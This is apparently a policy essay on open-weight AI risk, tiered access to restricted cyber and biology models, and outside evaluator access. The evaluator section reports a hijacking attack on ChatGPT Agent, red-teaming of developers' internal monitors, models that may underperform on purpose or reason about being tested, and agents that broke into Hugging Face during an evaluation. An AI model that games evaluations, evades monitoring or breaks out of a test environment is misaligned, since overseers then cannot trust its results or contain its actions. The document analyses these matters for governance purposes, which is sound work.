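Evidence of actual harm is growing, but little of it measures how much harm open weights add. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This shows that criminals find an open-weight model useful, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it, since the hackers could have used another model or ordinary hacking tools. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, and warned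 against taking this as evidence of safety. They are right that models could cross a dangerous threshold unnoticed if nobody tests for it. Still, the claim that open weights add serious harm is better supported for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, and nobody has a reliable figure for either.

### How far open models lag behind

Withholding a closed model's weights keeps its capabilities out of general circulation only until an open-weight model matches them. Several organisations have estimated how long that takes, including Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government; and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which does the same for the British government.

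| Who estimated it, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Open and closed models on various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and a comparable US model | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

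The 2024 range comes from Özcan and colleagues, and the CAISI figures come from the National Law Review. The rows measure different things, so the fall from 22 months to 4 is not a trend. The lag can disappear on a single skill. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights within two weeks. The lag on a dangerous skill may likewise differ from the overall lag, so AISI's narrower figure is the most useful for decisions about cyberattacks.

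A company at the closed frontier that withholds its weights delays misuse by roughly four to eight months. If nobody uses that time to prepare, the same harm happens later. The delay is long enough to repair many software flaws if the company helps defenders find them, as Anthropic tried to do by giving selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, but much too short to replace old hospital equipment or build a new vaccine industry.

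The calculation is different for the developer of the best open-weight model. If that developer withholds its weights, people who want a free download will turn to the second-best open model, so the delay lasts only until that model catches up. A company such as Moonshot could reasonably say that its restraint would achieve little while several rivals publish. Each rival could say the same, although it would matter a great deal if they all held back.

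Distillation may shorten the lag, and a shortage of chips lengthens it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek, which relied on better memory management and synthetic data. Just Security concludes that controls can gain time but are unlikely to succeed once open weights have spread innovation around the world. The lag would also grow if the leading open developers stopped publishing their weights. Alibaba has already unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without them.

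### What people get from open weights

Some of the best evidence about the dangers of open weights exists because researchers had access to the weights. The researchers who stripped the safety training from Llama 2 did not need Meta's permission, and anyone with the same files could check their work. Publishing weights has also led to many derived models. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen family is the basis for about 40 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face. The number of derivatives measures activity more than scientific value, but a developer's staff would probably not approve that many experiments one by one.

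Privacy is a more direct benefit. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to anyone else. Anthropic saw companies' passwords in requests that Moonshot relayed. Those companies would have kept their passwords private if they had run Kimi's weights on their own machines.

American companies mostly give commercial reasons for using Chinese open-weight models. Two committees of the US House of Representatives asked Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, why they use these models. All three named performance, cost, speed and flexibility, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Airbnb said that open-weight models gave it full flexibility and proprietary ones only a limited amount, and Anysphere built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5. American models can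 cost up to 30 times more per token through an API, but this comparison applies only to hosted use, because the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run the models itself. Openness probably explains part of the price difference, since any cloud company can host a published model and undercut the others, but distillation and smaller models may also contribute.

The American order of June 2026 strengthened the case for independence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, advertising access without borders, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. At that month's G7 summit, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight.

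Open weights protect their holder from being cut off but not from falling behind. A company can keep its copy of Kimi K3 for decades, but it will get the next version only if Moonshot chooses to publish it. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to the strategy of the telecoms company Huawei: give away the weights, sell the products around them and own the resulting dependency. The House committees likewise call global dependence a deliberate Chinese strategy. Still, depending on a supplier for new versions is less serious than depending on it for continued access, because a customer whose supplier stops publishing still has a working model and time to find another supplier.

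Estimates for the whole economy are less useful. Özcan and colleagues cite one that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's output, but they acknowledge that they are reasoning by analogy because few studies have measured the effect of open-weight models.

### National policies

The United States has mostly not restricted its own open-weight developers. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, as Toh and Jain recount. It advised the government to build the capacity to monitor open models and to act if they became more capable. The NTIA's conclusion was provisional, and it concerned much weaker models than today's.

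The first American export control on weights also did not apply to open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie, a law firm. The Commerce Department introduced the rule in January 2025, requiring a licence for closed weights trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The government later said it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

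*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August 2026 that American open-weight models are exempt from the voluntary federal review of new frontier models under Executive Order 14409. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check its exact scope or the reason for the exemption. The exemption is odd on safety grounds alone, because review before release is most valuable for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. If a government finds a problem in a hosted model after release, it can ask the host to fix it. The most likely explanation for the exemption is competition with China, since the House committees want the United States to build its own open-weight industry.

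American officials worry more about using Chinese open models than about publishing American ones. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). The government had not restricted their use at that point. Disclosure would reveal the large deployments that billing records miss, but it would not make any of the models safer.

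The European Union focuses on the period before release. Its voluntary July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before publishing them. It also encourages open-weight developers to document their models clearly and tell later users about the risks.

China is considering the most direct control. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* (July 2026) discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting overseas transfers of weights and training data. A draft followed on 16 October that would require an export licence for the weights and other core technology of certain large models. In ChinaTalk's reading, it would cover any model that passes one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion weights, or a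 place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. That reading would cover fewer models.

No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and only four had reached the second. The ranking test could cover many more, because the draft names no ranking body and testers often disagree. ChinaTalk also points out that a developer can avoid the size test by building a model with just under 2 trillion weights.

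The draft is less clear about open release. It exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rule takes effect. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the ministry promises automatic licensing for new exports involving open-source development, under which a company registers and proceeds. An interim registration duty already applies. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. The draft could therefore do little more than register releases, or it could let officials stop one by deciding that a particular model does not qualify for the automatic licence. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills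 Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments can still act before publication by requiring permission, which is the first step in the Chinese draft, and they can restrict access to computing power. An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that rent out a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Such a rule can slow the training of the next large model. It does much less to limit the use of a model that people already have, since someone with eight suitable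 chips can run Mistral Large 4.

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. That would be prudent, if only because a court might otherwise strike down the whole system after developers had begun relying on it.

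### Between publishing and withholding

A developer can host a model first and publish the weights later. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it opened the weights in August 2026. This is a better use of delay than a fixed waiting period because the time goes into repairs.

Another rule would be to publish only once an equally capable open model exists. In the hospital example, that would reduce the marginal risk to about zero. The developer would lose the prestige of being first, and users would lose a few months of cheaper access. But if every developer followed the rule, each would wait for another to go first and nobody would publish. The rule therefore works for a single cautious company, but a law covering all developers would need a different condition, such as an independent test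 of what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose making openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment before release.

Toh and Jain would base access on capability. Small models for teaching would have open weights, more capable research models might require registration or a gated download, and the most capable models would not be available for public download. This keeps many of the benefits of openness, because a student or a small business seldom needs a frontier model. It offers less to a government that wants independence from American suppliers, because it wants its own copy of the most capable models.

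Verified downloads, in which the developer checks each applicant's identity before sending the files, become less secure as more people receive them. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, by carelessness or on purpose. With 30 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 percent. With 1,000 recipients, it is 63 percent. The real chance per recipient is unknown and depends on how well each one protects its computers, but the leak of LLaMA's weights after a week suggests that it isn't tiny. Identity checks can therefore work for sharing with a few dozen laboratories that have good security, but they cannot keep a model restricted once thousands of people have the file.

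## Tiered access: how developers decide who may use a restricted model

Under tiered access, a developer hosts a model and varies what each class of user may do with it. This lets thousands of people use a dangerous capability without the developer sending them all the weights, which would be unsafe. Developers vet people for restricted tiers through trusted access programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for cybersecurity and for biology.

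### The parts of a tier

A tier consists of a model, its safeguards, and rules on who may join, what uses are permitted, what records the developer keeps, and when someone can be removed. Two tiers can use the same model and differ in everything else. For instance, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone may use Fable, but if a user asks it for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), an automatic filter sends the request to one of Anthropic's weaker Opus models. Mythos answers such requests itself for vetted users whose tier covers exploits.

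### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to a short list of organisations. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, including through penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

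In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They came from sectors such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access.

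A week later Anthropic offered the model in two versions, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Anthropic says it has found no critical-severity way around Fable's cyber safeguards, but the US government suspended both models within days. DIGIT reports that Mythos 5 returned first to a group of government-approved American organisations.

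In August, Anthropic began to offer Mythos's results to people who could not prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. The company's product Claude Security therefore uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask for an exploit. A developer can offer this kind of access to people it has hardly vetted. However, it only suits tasks that someone can define in advance, so it does not suit an investigator in the middle of an attack, who needs to ask questions that nobody anticipated.

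On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme that had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on weaker models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The combined programme has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. A red team imitates attackers to test an organisation's defences.

Biologists waited longer for access. Fable answers more elementary biology and medical questions than it did at first, but it still passes research and development queries to Opus models. This restriction keeps useful capabilities from researchers. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 chosen targets did so in outside laboratories, against a typical rate of 10 to 15 percent. When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership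 with the US government. By November, organisations could apply to join, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders. On 30 April, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

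The terms on OpenAI's application form allow a company's own staff to do defensive and authorised security work, such as vulnerability research. Customers may not share their credentials or sell the capabilities to others without written consent. A separate government version covers only defensive work for an approved government mission, and excludes offensive operations even by the state. Contractors may use their access for that mission but not to protect their own offices.

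In biology, OpenAI offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before admitting it.

| Programme | Model and safeguards | Who may join | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (public) | Filters on most cyberattack work and research biology | Anyone | Code review, finding flaws in one's own source code, general use |
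| Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Finding and fixing flaws in critical software |
| Defense Access | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber blocks | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | The same models with still fewer blocks | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
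| Specialized Access | The same models with the fewest blocks | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos with looser biology safeguards and all others in place | Vetted life-science professionals | Professional research and development |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI's most capable models for cyber work | Verified companies and individuals | Defensive and authorised security work |
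| Life Science Research Special Access | Less restricted OpenAI services | Selected institutions | Beneficial life-science research |

### What the filters still stop

Anthropic measured how much the safeguards differ between its cyber tiers by having Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-stage attacks, five times each under each tier's settings. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the filters for unvetted users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the filters blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

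The Red Team result, 68 percent, is practically the same as the 67.6 percent that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model with no safeguards. This is by design, because red teams imitate attacks. Filters still block some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but they gave no protection against a malicious member for the attacks in the test. That protection has to come from vetting members beforehand and detecting misuse afterwards.

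Detecting misuse depends on records, so Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data by default. Some companies have an exemption, and a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is meant to let more of them keep the data in cloud storage they control. Under that system the customer, not Anthropic, does any human review by default. A bank could well catch a rogue employee this way, but if the organisation itself is malicious, its reviewers are unlikely to report it.

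Developers can remove customers on broad grounds. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* allows the company to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic may also remove participants that use the programme to serve customers without approval. OpenAI may suspend a customer without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. Except for some government bodies, a customer that breaks the terms must also cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. This gives customers a strong reason to monitor their staff, but it could also deter small firms that could not afford the liability from one employee's misconduct.

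### Does a head start help defenders?

Anthropic's main argument for restricting Mythos is that it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model. This works only if, before then, partners find and repair the flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, and users install the repairs.

There is good evidence that partners find flaws. Before the launch, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total are rated high or critical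 in severity.

The total is uncertain. ETV Bharat notes that it comes from 33 survey reports and that organisations classified their findings differently. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic may have reached that estimate by scaling up from 33 organisations to the 200 or so in Glasswing, which would multiply the total by about six. But the organisations that answered could easily be the ones with the most to report.

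Repair has been much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches by early October, or roughly 1,550 a month since April. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7 percent of the total has been repaired. Even if every patch had gone to a flaw rated high or critical, nearly 24,000 such flaws would remain, and fixing them at the same pace would take another 15 months. The UK's AI Security Institute put open models only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so attackers would have a comparable model long before the repairs were finished. The true pace may be better, because partners may not have reported every patch and one patch can fix several flaws.

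Some companies have sped up patching. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. In October, however, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Security experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also consider repair the bottleneck. Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, so anyone slow to install the patch may be worse off than before.

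Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is probably the most favourable case, since it controls its own code and can send updates straight to users. Help Net Security quotes its engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs. That is the expected result under the head-start argument. But he added that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, so a product that one model has searched thoroughly can still contain many flaws that the next model will find. Defenders would therefore need a new head start with each generation.

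Attackers may also already have models that can find some flaws. When Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic responded that other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same ones. If so, restricting Mythos gave defenders no lead on those flaws.

On this evidence, the head start mainly helps organisations that can repair software quickly. Anthropic has funded some repair with $35 million in credits for open-source security. But free access to a model doesn't replace the maintainers, many of them volunteers, who have to check each fix.

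### How strict should the vetting be?

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted tier and 10 of them are malicious. If the developer's check catches 90 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the honest ones, it refuses 9 of the 10 malicious applicants and about 500 honest ones. About 98 percent of refused applicants are therefore honest, even though the check is fairly accurate, because so few applicants are malicious.

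Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much harm one malicious user can do. Let B be the benefit of admitting an honest user and H the harm done by a malicious one. The value of the programme is

V = (honest users admitted × B) − (malicious users admitted × H).

The check prevents 9H of harm at a cost of about 500B, so it is better than no check if H is more than about 55 times B. If B is $10,000, for example, the check is worth using when a malicious user would do more than about $555,000 of damage.

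The developer could also use a stricter check, which catches 99 percent of malicious applicants but refuses 20 percent of honest ones. On average, this check would admit 0.1 malicious users and refuse about 2,000 honest ones.

| Harm by one malicious user | V with no check | V with the ordinary check | V with the strict check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $98.9 million | $94.8 million | $79.9 million | No check |
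| $5 million | $49.9 million | $89.9 million | $79.4 million | Ordinary check |
| $50 million | −$400 million | $44.9 million | $74.9 million | Strict check |
| $1 billion | −$9.9 billion | −$905 million | −$20 million | Admit nobody |

All of these numbers are invented, and neither company has published its real error rates, but the pattern supports having several tiers instead of one. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews every applicant in depth together with the US government. Consistent with the calculation, reviews are slower for tiers whose members could do more harm.

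Wrongly refusing a defender access to a restricted tier also does less harm if the defender can still do useful work with the public model or a lower tier. Anthropic recorded about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it gives Red Team applicants who qualify for a lower tier access to that tier while they wait. Fewer blocks and interim access both reduce B, the extra benefit of admission, which makes a strict check easier to justify.

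Anthropic allows a refused applicant to reapply after seven days. If the check's mistakes were independent each time and everyone refused tried once more, the number of honest people shut out would fall from about 500 to 25, but the expected number of malicious users admitted would rise from 1 to 1.9. In practice, the developer can remember why it refused someone, which should make a liar's second attempt harder than the first.

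### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The calculation assumes that malicious users apply for access. Just Security reported a breach in which Mythos Preview was accessed through one of Anthropic's vendors. Whoever got in never went through the check, so even one that caught every malicious applicant would not have stopped them.

The breach shows that a short list of members is not enough to keep outsiders out of a tier. Each member and supplier has employees, devices and passwords, and an intruder needs only one weak point. If 200 organisations each filled the 25 places that Specialized Access allows, 5,000 people could use the tier with the fewest blocks.

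Current terms address much of this risk. For Red Team Access, an organisation must state that it uses phishing-resistant logins, which a fake website cannot capture, and that it controls its staff's devices and outgoing network traffic. It must also run background checks. If an organisation exceeds the user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, the whole organisation loses access to the programme until it is back within the limit. OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who don't comply return to standard access.

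These rules make stolen passwords less useful. However, for several of Anthropic's security requirements, an organisation only has to attest that it complies, and a careless organisation may wrongly believe that it does. The rules also apply to customers, whereas the intruders came through one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic has to impose similar duties on its vendors through separate contracts.

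### Complaints about who decides

Applicants may be unable to tell from what developers have published whether they will be approved. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed general considerations, including an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to give up access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Later terms are more specific about evidence. A penetration testing firm, for example, can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw, but meeting the description does not guarantee approval. OpenAI says it weighs factors such as identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which could favour large firms.

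Attackers could use exact criteria to work out what to fake, which is a fair reason for a developer to keep quiet about how it detects forged documents. It is a much weaker reason to be vague about which countries or kinds of customer count against an applicant, because an applicant's country and customer type are hard to fake, and honest applicants would save time by knowing the criteria.

Neither company's published terms offer an appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic in effect answers that people can reapply with better evidence, and that they keep the public models and any lower tier they qualified for. Reapplying works well when the problem is missing paperwork. The AppSec Santa newsletter describes a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Reapplying helps less when the company understood the applicant correctly and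 considers them too risky. Developers need to be able to suspend a suspected attacker at once, but they could let an independent reviewer look at the decision a week later.

The more serious complaint is that restricted access gives some companies commercial power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage in cybersecurity, which used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure, now also comes from access to models. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks but not their smaller rivals. A consulting firm with access can also do work that others cannot easily match. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), one analyst at Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight systems in 12 days, which the firm says would otherwise have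 taken a larger team several months.

Anthropic also competes with some of the companies it vets. Its Claude Security product has run on Mythos since August. In October, Anthropic opened applications for firms that wanted to do security work for clients, but it was not yet reviewing applications for products that customers would operate themselves. It now accepts applications for defensive products of this kind, but only if customers cannot prompt or otherwise direct the model.

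These limits have a reasonable safety case, since each product that lets customers prompt the model gives access to people whom Anthropic has not vetted. Anthropic has also widened access considerably since April. A small testing firm without an accreditation can now qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, can document recent work and provides public information about its services. But the safety case doesn't explain why a company that sells security products should decide which competitors may use its best model. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the ideal home for its large cybersecurity projects. Under the terms in force in December, Anthropic still decides whom to admit, and the US government is involved only in the highest cyber tier and the biology programme.

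## Access for outside evaluators and public testing institutes

Outside evaluators use a model to check whether the developer's statements about its safety are true, whereas customers in a restricted tier use it for their own work. Evaluators have sufficient access if they would probably find out when a statement is false. Access that is sufficient for checking one statement can therefore be nearly useless for checking another.

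### What three safety claims require

If a developer claims that its model cannot break into a well-defended network, an evaluator can refute the claim by getting the model to do it, and ordinary prompts may be enough. Failed attempts prove much less. If a model fails n independent attempts, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 50 failures, the true rate could still be almost 6 percent. At that rate, an attacker who also made 50 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

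The calculation also assumes that the evaluator is as good as the attacker at getting results from the model. A model may fail a test because it refuses, has poor software tools, or deliberately underperforms. The evaluator therefore needs a version without refusals, permission to fine-tune it, and enough time and computing power to build good tools. OpenAI supplied part of this for outside tests of GPT-5. It provided early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and versions with fewer safeguards, and where needed it agreed not to retain test data.

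To test a product's safeguards, an evaluator has to attack the product with its filters on, as a criminal would. An ordinary account is enough to find a failure, but knowing the design makes the search faster. In July 2025, the US testing institute CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that early access helped CAISI understand how the system fitted together. CAISI found two flaws that it first thought attackers could not use. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

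Customers never see some safeguards, such as the systems that monitor a developer's own AI agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent a staff member to attack part of Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks. Later, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies and could not have run either exercise with only a customer account.

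The claim that a model does not hide its aims is the hardest to check, because a model that did hide them would give reassuring answers. Testers can put it in situations where misbehaving would benefit it, but it may detect that it is being tested. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reasoned about its evaluation environment. According to METR, ordinary testing before release cannot rule out that further training is just making models better at evading monitoring. An evaluator would need the model's unedited reasoning, checkpoints, training data and records of what the model did inside the company.

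When evaluators get access also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Evaluators can learn about these procedures only from documents and staff.

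| Claim | What prompts alone can show | What a fuller check needs | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do X | That it can, if an attempt works | A version without refusals, fine-tuning, good tools, many attempts | Whether someone will find a better method |
| The safeguards hold | That they fail, if an attack works | The released product and its design documents; staff-level access for internal monitors | Attacks nobody has tried |
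| The model does not hide its aims | Very little | Unedited reasoning, checkpoints, training data, records of internal use, activations, interviews | Whether anyone would recognise a well-hidden aim |

### Are prompts enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients (how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output). The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

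Casper and colleagues argue that each added form of access makes a clean result more informative. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat a safeguard instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that training has suppressed but not removed, and activations may show how the model reached an answer. Documents help the auditor decide where to look. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, since a finding of no problems means little without that information.

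*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work the same way on any model, are easy to repeat, and show how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' conclusion that black-box access is insufficient, since some audits need more than the minimum. A large set of prompts may be all an auditor needs to test the claim that a chatbot gives equally good advice to men and women. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case when the claim concerns hidden aims or internal monitoring.

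One objection to deeper access is that every evaluator with sensitive access gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Outside tests can also go wrong. OpenAI described incidents in cyber tests by two outside groups. The British institute AISI had deliberately given models internet access and turned off their cyber filters. The security company Irregular had meant to isolate its tests, but a configuration error let models reach the internet. These incidents are a good argument for stricter test environments, but not for leaving the tests to developers, since the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own evaluation.

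Developers also fear losing trade secrets. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside the company could take information to rivals. Proposals under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. If the bar applied to whole organisations, it would reduce the supply of evaluators, because few organisations have the expertise and METR works with both companies.

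*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that developers and evaluators both need to keep some information private from each other. A developer that sees the test questions can train its model on them and raise the score without making the model safer. The paper suggests cryptography and special hardware as a solution.

An enclave can protect both the developer and the evaluator, because the weights and the test questions stay inside it and only the agreed results come out. Its hardware also produces an attestation, signed evidence of which code ran. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of such an enclave with the auditing organisation AVERI on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Rebuilding the model entirely from open-source components was too much work, so Google's proprietary code remained and AVERI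 could not inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google.

The pilot's report put the extra computing cost below 5 percent, citing measurements by the chip maker Nvidia. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, which should cost less per audit if companies reuse the same contracts and software. Enclaves are well suited to testing claims that a model lacks a certain ability, because a test score can leave the enclave without revealing a trade secret. They help much less in checking for hidden aims, because evaluators then have to read internal records, question staff and publish some of their evidence.

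### What Anthropic and OpenAI now allow

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release or reviewed a developer's own report. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

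In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outsiders "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started receiving such access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms below come mainly from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and from the OpenAI and Apollo announcements quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

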